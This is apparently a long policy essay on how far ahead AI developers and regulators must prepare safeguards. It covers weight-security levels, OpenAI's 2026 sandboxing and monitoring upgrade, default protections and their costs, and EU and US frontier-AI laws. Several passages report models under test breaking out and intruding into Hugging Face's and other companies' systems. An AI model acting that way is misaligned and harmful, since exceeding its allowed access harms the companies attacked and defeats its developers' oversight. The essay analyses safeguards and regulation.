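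Most companies would have to move up several security levels. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart (2025) made much the same guess in the talk *Security*, adding that a few companies might have begun on SL4 and that some were well behind. Neither estimate comes from an audit.

The techniques and know-how behind a model need protection as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this knowledge, which a thief may be able to pick up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. That protection needs to be in place before training starts, and so before the first checkpoint exists.

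### Work on the highest level

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed that the US government lead a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the hardware, software, vetting procedures and buildings that SL5 requires, so that the country could adopt SL5 quickly if necessary. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo suggested starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them. These sites could also be used in an emergency to secure models that turned out to be dangerous after training.

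*AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives three reasons for involving the government. Private firms lack powers such as counterintelligence. Each extra layer of protection costs a company more, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Companies also cannot conduct foreign relations, so partnerships with the government could help manage international security risks. Ladish guessed that full protection might take about a third of an AI company's budget.

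The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been working on the problem since March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The institute expects that without a change of course, AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

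The group's draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, starts with the requirements that take longest to meet. SL5 is designed to withstand an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 expert attackers, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues think companies could have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but only if they start now, because the slowest requirements "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

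Chips are one reason safeguards take so long. The standard requires AI chips that keep a model's weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, and current commercial chips fall short. Such features take years to develop, so an AI company has to influence the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed.

The standard also affects how a developer can train, because it keeps the weights inside "enclaves", each in a single building with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites. A company that has designed a run around several distant data centres could not adopt SL5 halfway through without redesigning the run.

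SL5 therefore takes several years to prepare and then about six months to switch on. A capability forecast might give enough warning to switch it on in time, but hardly enough to prepare it.

### OpenAI's upgrade in 2026

OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards in a hurry after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then examined each workload individually. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed more changes.

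OpenAI moved workloads that run model-written code into stronger sandboxes, or sealed-off environments. It changed its network so that compromising one workload would not automatically give an attacker access to the internet or other internal systems. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing access rights. When tests in August suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI applied its strictest rules to that model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet those rules. The paused Astra workloads could not resume until staff moved them to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

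OpenAI was well placed to move quickly. It could stop the work, assign its own engineers to the problem and make most of the changes in clusters it already had. Even so, the upgrade was unfinished after several weeks. A developer that also needed a new building or a new kind of chip would have waited far longer.

Monitoring also takes computation and staff time for as long as the model is in use. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

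OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights) uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference itself. If a developer with enough chips for 100 units of inference monitors all of its inference, monitoring takes about 17 units and leaves 83 for useful work. To keep doing 100 units of useful work, the developer has to order more chips in advance, so even a software safeguard can have a hardware lead time. Monitoring must take less than 20% of all OpenAI's computation, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company has not disclosed how much of the total it monitors.

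### When the work has to start

If an upgrade takes 18 months and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, the developer needs a head start of

points gained per year × lead time in years = 14 × 1.5 = 21 points.

The upgrade must begin when models are 21 points short of the threshold. For a threshold of 180, that means starting at 159, about where the best models were in March 2026. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the upgrade must begin 42 points short, at 138, a level the best models reached in late 2024.

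The same calculation gives very different answers for different safeguards:

| Work | Lead time | Head start at 14 points a year | Head start at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating SL5 once everything is prepared (the task force's goal) | 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| Most of RAND's urgent measures | 1 year | 14 | 28 |
| The upgrade in the example | 18 months | 21 | 42 |
| RAND's measures against the most capable attackers | 5 years | 70 | 140 |

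A trigger 70 points below a threshold of 180 would be at 110. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 130 in June 2024, so every leading model since then would have set it off. A trigger that low would not distinguish between leading models, so a fixed date would work about as well. A law could require companies to finish the slow preparation by a fixed date and use a capability trigger only for the last six months of work, for which a head start of 7 to 14 points is enough.

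A change in the growth rate is especially awkward once work on the safeguard has begun. Suppose a developer starts 21 points below the threshold, as planned, and growth doubles to 28 points a year the next day. Models then cross the threshold after 9 months, 9 months before the safeguard is ready. A cautious developer would therefore plan for both fast growth and delays. If growth were 28 points a year and the upgrade took two years instead of 18 months, the developer would need to start 56 points below the threshold.

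For some thresholds, it is already too late to complete an 18-month upgrade in time. The record was 174 in November 2026, 6 points below 180, and at 14 points a year models would close that gap in about five months. An upgrade begun that month would leave 13 months of exposure, or more than 15 if growth doubled. It would be ready in time only for thresholds of 195 and above, or 216 and above at the doubled rate.

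Models also improve in steps. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5, released five months earlier. A developer could find that one model is 25 points short, decide to wait, and find the next only 13.5 points short, with less than a year left. The developer should add the size of a likely step to its head start, and measure from its best internal model rather than its best public one.

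AI could shorten some lead times. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and they could speed up the search for flaws in a company's code. They are less likely to speed up pouring concrete, making chips or checking a new employee's background. Attackers will have the same models, and Nevo argues that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly because they have to test them and get approval. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so SL3 may come to require more measures while a company is still working towards it.

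### Promises to be ready in time

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safeguards those models required. The sixfold safety buffer described earlier was supposed to give the company time to prepare.

The October 2024 version allowed for more delay. If a model crossed a threshold before the full safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave similar protection. If those were impossible, it promised stronger steps, such as withdrawing the model or deleting its weights. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and put it into effect about a week later. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a company should not lower a requirement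 at the last minute to meet it.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that a single company could not achieve the strongest safeguards, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, relies heavily on the public risk reports described earlier.

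The argument about competition is reasonable, and Nevo also thinks that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security when its competitors don't. But the old promise gave Anthropic a commercial reason to start early, because late safeguards would have delayed its next model. Without an automatic pause, that reason is weaker. The change also suggests that voluntary promises are least reliable for slow, expensive safeguards, which most need an early start.

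Other companies had promised less. Nevo pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. But in August 2026, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic did not. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should get as much time as they need to meet a safety standard, rather than observe a fixed delay.

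### The regulator's own lead time

A regulator also needs time to prepare. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final rule before it takes effect. The comment period often lasts one or two months, but drafting and revision take much longer. In March 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents and gave the responsible agency two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. IAPS, which wants the rule to cover AI data centres, still described it as forthcoming.

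At 14 points a year, capability rises 49 points on the index in those three and a half years, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2. If developers wait for the final rule before starting an 18-month upgrade, the two lead times total five years, during which capability rises 70 points.

Security rules also need a technical standard to refer to. RAND did not intend its levels to serve as one, and IAPS found that no security standard specific to AI data centres existed. Work has since begun, and the US standards agency NIST scheduled July 2026 workshop talks on a standard for SL3, the draft for SL5 and a framework for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, discusses a draft NIST framework.

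Staffing may take just as long. NTIA, which advises the US president on telecommunications, concluded in a report on open models that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from foundation models. A new regulator would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists, usually with less money. Hiring would take even longer if those specialists needed security clearances, and Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the AI industry.

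A legislature can shorten the wait by writing the main duties into the law and leaving only technical details to the agency. It can also fund the agency early, so that hiring can start while officials are still debating the threshold. Inspectors, secure offices and experienced testers will be useful wherever the threshold is set.

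## Applying safeguards by default and lifting them after tests

Protection by default is meant to work without an accurate forecast. The developer treats every model in a certain class as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

The class of models covered by default could be every model above a certain size, usually measured by training compute, which the developer knows in advance. It could also be every successor to a model that was already very capable. Anthropic applied a successor rule to one undemanding duty when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did so because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement was becoming more subjective. A size threshold misses small models that are unusually capable for their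 compute. A successor rule can catch those, but it misses the first model from a new company, so a law would probably need both.

### Heim and Koessler's version

Heim and Koessler argue that the more burdensome a duty is, the more accurately its trigger should measure risk. Training compute is a crude measure, so they would use it to trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Expensive or lasting duties should depend on a more direct measure, such as a capability evaluation. Where compute does trigger a strict duty, the threshold should be higher, so that the duty affects only a few wealthy companies.

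Any precautions based on compute must therefore be removable. Heim and Koessler apply this to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report how they protected the weights of very large models. They expected companies to improve their security in response, and they supported this as long as a company could relax its security after establishing that its model stayed below a given level of capability or was otherwise safe enough.

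### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied safeguards by default when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the policy also required them for any model the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

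Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections before it knew how capable Opus 4 would be. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready early and expected to need practice in getting them right.

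Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tested. These results were worrying, but Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

ASL-3 covered both misuse and theft. To prevent misuse, Anthropic used language models to filter users' requests and Opus 4's answers, blocking a narrow range of dangerous material. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, and vetted customers could get exemptions. To prevent theft, the company used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust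 these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The company activated ASL-3 at launch. That was early enough for filters, which matter once people can use the model, but the weights had needed protection since the first valuable checkpoint.

### OpenAI's planning assumption

OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High cyber capability. A model at this level could use previously unknown flaws to develop working attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies and industrial sites.

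OpenAI's evidence was a trend in scores on a set of hacking challenges. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI judged the November model to be below High but expected other models to cross that threshold soon. Its preparations included training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its products for attacks, and having outside experts try to get past its defences. It also planned to give vetted security workers greater access to its models' abilities.

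OpenAI used the assumption to guide its preparations but did not classify each model by it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High. OpenAI had studied severe past attacks and found that each required three skills: discovering serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. Its reviewers decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough.

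GPT-5.3-Codex passed the tests for all three skills in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing them is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests are easier than attacks on real, defended networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule this out. On two of the tests, the model improved little or not at all on its predecessor. It scored 90% against 87% for consistency, and the two were level on the professional hacking challenges.

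OpenAI thus prepared its safeguards by default and used tests to decide when to switch them on. This works for software safeguards that a developer can activate quickly once they are ready. Safeguards for the Critical level have to come earlier, and the company's written policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also covers models "forecasted to reach" that level. OpenAI's precautions with Astra likewise began with a suspicion, which the company later confirmed.

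### When a default is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model crosses the threshold before tests settle the matter. Let H be the harm that the safeguard would prevent in that time if the model did cross, and K the cost of the safeguard. Protecting by default is worthwhile if

p × H > K,

which is the same as saying that p must be higher than K/H, the break-even probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's next model has a 10% chance of crossing a threshold for biological weapons, and that tests will take six months to show whether it does. The developer is considering a misuse filter and an isolated data centre.

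| | Misuse filter | Isolated data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (K) | $10 million for six months | $5 billion to build |
| Harm prevented if the model crosses (H) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm prevented (p × H) | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Break-even probability (K/H) | 1% | 50% |
| Worth having by default? | Yes | No |

The data centre prevents ten times as much harm as the filter but costs 500 times as much. The break-even probability also determines how good a forecast the developer needs. If the developer can't tell whether the chance of crossing is 5% or 60%, it should still install the filter, but it can't tell whether the data centre is worth the cost. A default therefore removes the need for an accurate forecast only when the safeguard costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

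Lifting safeguards also saves less money on the data centre than on the filter. If tests clear the model after six months, the developer can switch off the filter and stop paying for it. It can also relax some of the data centre's rules, but it has already spent the $5 billion.

But the data centre can protect many models. Suppose there is an 80% chance that at least one model trained there over the next five years will cross the threshold, and that the harm prevented would again be $10 billion. The expected benefit is then $8 billion, which is more than the building costs. This is another reason to set a fixed date for slow security work instead of deciding model by model.

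A developer that is free to choose may decide differently, because it pays for the safeguard while other people suffer most of the harm. If it expected to bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the $10 million filter would be worth only $5 million to it. This is the main argument for legally requiring such a default.

The rule depends on an estimate of harm, and estimates for rare catastrophes are largely guesses. If a stolen model would cause $100 billion of preventable harm instead of $10 billion, the break-even probability for the data centre falls to 5%, and this model alone justifies building it. A regulator that uses the rule should publish its estimate of harm so that others can challenge it.

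### The cost of protecting harmless models

If each model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, about nine in ten of the protected models will turn out to be harmless. In the example, filters for ten models would cost $100 million, including $90 million for harmless ones, to prevent $1 billion of harm from the tenth. This is worthwhile for society, but developers of harmless models still have to pay for the filters, which also block legitimate questions from biologists.

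Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that such costs can be manageable. Its early tests indicated that the filters would need only "moderate" extra computation, and in February 2026 the company judged that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. These are Anthropic's own descriptions, and a smaller developer might find the same measures much harder to afford. Heim and Koessler note that better methods and cheaper chips will bring more small companies above any fixed compute threshold, which is one reason to raise it over time. If a model proves harmless, the developer can still reuse its filters and security controls for the next one.

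Default safeguards are a bigger problem for a developer that wants to publish its weights, because it can't both publish them and protect them from theft. Requiring weight security by default bars that developer from publishing until the model passes the tests. A regulator could limit the delay by setting itself a deadline for accepting or rejecting the test results.

### Proving that an ability is absent

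No set of tests can prove that a model will never help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

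Lifting a safeguard doesn't require proof, only enough evidence to bring p below the break-even probability. A developer can often provide this by showing that the model lacks something the danger requires, as OpenAI did when it found GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent. This stops working once a model passes every such test, but by then the probability of danger is much higher, so the safeguards should usually stay.

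How much a reassuring result lowers p depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model. Suppose a test gives reassuring results for 90% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones. If 10% of 1,000 models are dangerous, 810 harmless models and 20 dangerous ones would get a reassuring result. The chance that a model with such a result is dangerous is then 20 in 830, or 2.4%.

That is still above the filter's break-even probability of 1%, so the filter should stay on. Removing it would be justified only if the test missed fewer than about 8% of dangerous models. The same result would justify lifting a safeguard with a break-even probability of 5%. The safeguards that do the least damage when kept are therefore the hardest to justify lifting.

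Better elicitation makes tests less likely to miss a dangerous capability. In its biology tests, for example, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for inability.

### Defaults that nobody lifts

A temporary safeguard can easily become permanent. In February 2026, nine months after saying that it might remove ASL-3 from Opus 4, Anthropic was applying the standard to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model. In its current policy, in effect since July, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the protections. OpenAI has a similar record in biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it first activated its High safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and was still applying them the following year, to GPT-5.3-Codex.

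The companies may well have been right to keep these safeguards, because each generation of models was more capable than the last and danger grew more likely. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But officials might also keep a safeguard that has become pointless. If they lift one too early and a disaster follows, people will blame them, whereas few will notice the burden of one that stays too long.

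A law can counter this by giving each default safeguard an expiry date and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for any renewal. It should allow renewal when the evidence is inconclusive, because otherwise a developer could escape the safeguard by testing slowly. It could also name in advance the tests and scores that would justify lifting the safeguard. If models of a certain size keep passing the tests, the regulator can raise the compute threshold to exempt all models of that size, as Heim and Koessler suggest.

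The regulator should also record whether a safeguard is in place because the regulator or the developer found the model dangerous, or only as a precaution. Anyone who later wants to lift the safeguard needs to know whether there is a finding of danger to overturn. People easily confuse precautions with findings. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although the company's announcement said it lacked definitive evidence.

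A developer may have to restore a safeguard if users discover new abilities in a model after the tests. It can switch a filter back on quickly, but it can't recover stolen weights, so lifting weight security should require stronger evidence than lifting a filter.

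## Laws that start duties from compute or planned training

Lawmakers who want to protect models by default have mostly used training compute to define which models a law covers, with thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Duties under two laws with the same threshold can still start months apart, because one law may apply when a developer plans to train a model and the other only when the developer releases it.

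In a hypothetical training run, a developer plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaching 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the run passes 10²⁵ operations on day 6 and 10²⁶ on day 58, and ends on day 116. After post-training and internal use, the developer releases the model on day 240.

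### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Article 51 presumes once training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also add models trained with less compute.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Without the quoted clause, the developer in the example could wait until day 20. But the developer knows how much compute it will use once it has committed the chips, so if it settles the plan 60 days before training, the notice is due 46 days before training.

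The Act's recitals explain the law but don't create duties of their own. The reasoning in one of them is that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can know before training is complete that the model will pass the threshold.

"Becomes known" is still vague, since a company that keeps revising its plans could say it didn't know until late in the run. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore asks providers to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider can either multiply the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed and the share of that speed it expects to reach, or calculate the total from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens.

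The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in compute estimates. That makes no difference to a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but a provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ might actually use 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. The total also includes compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which a company may not have planned when pretraining starts. If it uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and then decides to use 3 × 10²⁴ more for reinforcement learning, the two-week notification period starts when it makes that decision.

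These rules mostly don't apply to companies that build on someone else's model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler's highest figure for fine-tuning large models was about 14%.

The notice must show that the model meets the condition. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject this argument. Before training, the provider could base it only on a forecast.

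Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also have four weeks from notifying the Commission to confirm their safety framework, the document that sets out how they will assess and reduce risks. In the example, the framework would be final 18 days before training.

### Whether the AI Act covers models under research

In summer 2026, models under test broke into other companies' systems, which raised the question of whether the Act covers a model before release. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagreed about whether it could, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,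 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies' best argument is in Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also defines a "provider" as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Together, these passages suggest that a company has no duties for a model that only its researchers have used.

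Article 2 does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. That definition poorly fits a model that accidentally escapes a test and breaks into a real company, because OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay isolated.

The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The two-week rule would also make little sense if a model did not legally exist until release, since a company can know about its compute many months earlier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with the large pretraining run, and providers should manage risk from then on. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's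 Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

A third reading falls between these two. According to a recital, the research exception does not affect the duty to comply once a model goes on the market. A company that releases a model might therefore have to show that it managed the risks during development, while a company that never releases it would have no obligations. This would give developers a reason to be careful, but the regulator could do little during training, when it might still prevent the model from being stolen or escaping.

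The dispute matters less for a model that was already on sale when it escaped from a test, because the provider's continuing duties, such as reporting serious incidents, would already apply. It matters a great deal for weight security. Article 55 requires adequate protection of the model and of the buildings and machines that hold it. In the example, that duty starts on day 1 if the Commission is right, but on day 240 if the companies are right, which is 124 days after pretraining produced its last checkpoint. The early notice depends on the same question, because a company that is not yet a provider would have nobody to notify.

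### American reporting rules that lapsed

The United States briefly had a rule that applied earlier in a model's development than the EU's. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop powerful models. The companies had to describe any "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the resulting weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

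The order defined the models of concern by their capabilities, including the ability to help a non-expert make biological weapons. Nobody could apply that definition to a model that did not exist yet, so the order used a compute threshold until Commerce could write a better test. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, which gave the government a second sign that a large training run was coming.

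In September 2024, Commerce proposed to turn this into a regular quarterly report. A company would have had to report if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to within the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. In the example, officials could have learned of the run as much as six months before day 1. But if a company planned and started a run between two reporting dates, training could have been under way for weeks before the report was due.

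The order required companies to report on their security but didn't require any particular level of it. A company could have complied by truthfully describing poor protection, though few would want to tell the government that their weights were easy to steal.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposal. The reporting had rested on a presidential order, so the next president could end it immediately. Its replacement, Executive Order 14409, applies late in a model's development. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators pointed out that the new order provides for a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and argued that a predictable process needs a statute.

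### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The first, California's SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. This settles whether a developer is covered before its run passes the threshold, which other laws leave open. In the example, a new developer comes under SB 53 on day 1, although its run won't pass 10²⁶ operations until day 58.

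Most of the early duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights against theft, and manage the risks of using their models internally.

The framework applies to the company as a whole, so it is already in force when an established developer starts its next training run, without a new trigger for each model. This avoids having to predict what the next model will be able to do, and it is probably the best feature of the state laws. But the company decides what the framework contains. A company that promised only modest security would comply with SB 53 as long as it kept the promise, and the state could do nothing if the next model needed stronger security.

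Other duties start later. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it makes the model available to others. The report covers the model's intended uses, and a large developer must add its assessments of catastrophic risk. In the example, that report is due on day 240. Between training and release, the main source of information is a summary of the risks from internal use. Large developers send this summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months unless they agree on another schedule.

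None of these documents has to mention a planned training run, so California might not learn that a developer had trained a model ten times larger than its last until staff were already using it.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The third law is Illinois's SB 315. The federal FRONTIER Act groups it with the other two as a closely related law on frontier safety, a field it describes as transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Such laws can show a state how a company manages its risks, but they don't give advance notice of a particular training run. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, also describes a consensus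 forming around published safety frameworks.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026. One difference is that the state laws define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as injury or loss of property. If someone stole a checkpoint on day 100 and hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the developer might not have to report the theft. A report would be most useful at that point, because officials could still warn likely victims or look for the thief.

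Using revenue to decide which developers are large causes another problem. A new company could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it on chips and train a very capable model before it had sold anything. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a report when it released the model, but it would not have to write a framework or publish a plan for protecting its weights, even though its low revenue would not make them less attractive to thieves.

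Congress could still override all three laws. The June draft of the federal Great American AI Act contained language that could do so, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026. Representative Lori Trahan published a revised version in November, but neither version is law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, was not formally a sponsor of the revision.

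The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The words about initiating training seem to make the law apply from day 1. But unlike SB 53, the text doesn't mention the compute a developer *intends* to use, so a developer could argue that there is no frontier model until the run passes 10²⁶ operations, on day 58. The developer could also argue that a model still in training isn't covered at all, because the bill counts only models that someone has "made available or used" in commerce. Congress could close both gaps by adding a few words about intended compute and use.

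The bill classifies developers by revenue and spending as well as compute. To count as a large developer, a company must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test improves on revenue alone because spending on chips is more closely tied to what makes a model dangerous. However, a company with almost no sales would still escape the large developer's duties, even if it met the spending test.

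Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework much like California's, including security for unpublished weights. The July text also directed a new official in the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would prevent companies from committing to very little. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. Because this rule covers development, it is one of the few American provisions that clearly apply before release.

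On the registration form, however, a company lists its name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what it is training or plans to train. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, less than half a percent of the $2.4 million a day that 50,000 chips cost at the price assumed earlier.

A newcomer could also complete most or all of a training run before its framework and registration are due. The deadline for both is 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, or a year after the law passes, whichever is later. If the developer in the example qualifies on day 1, the deadline falls when the run is more than three-quarters complete. If it qualifies on day 58, the deadline is day 148, after the run has ended. An established developer would normally have both in place already, so for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, the one-year wait after passage would matter more than the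 90 days.

Testing under the bill is partly continuous. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed outside body (an independent verification organisation) to assess whether its safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. The organisation would report at least every six months. This could uncover a problem well before release, but a 116-day training run could start and finish between two reports. The developer would have to publish its report on each model at release, as in California.

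The bill handles theft of model weights better than the state laws do. It would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed.

The July text let the Commerce official raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the official could not extend the law to a smaller model that had become dangerous by reasoning at length. The European Commission could designate such a model under the EU's law.

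The two versions differ sharply on state law. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and it was aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. They call it the least prescriptive of three serious federal bills because it sets no binding safety standards. Both versions would also let the government stop a dangerous model, and in the July text such an emergency order could apply to development as well as release.

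### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill's licensing system, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead have government staff do the testing.

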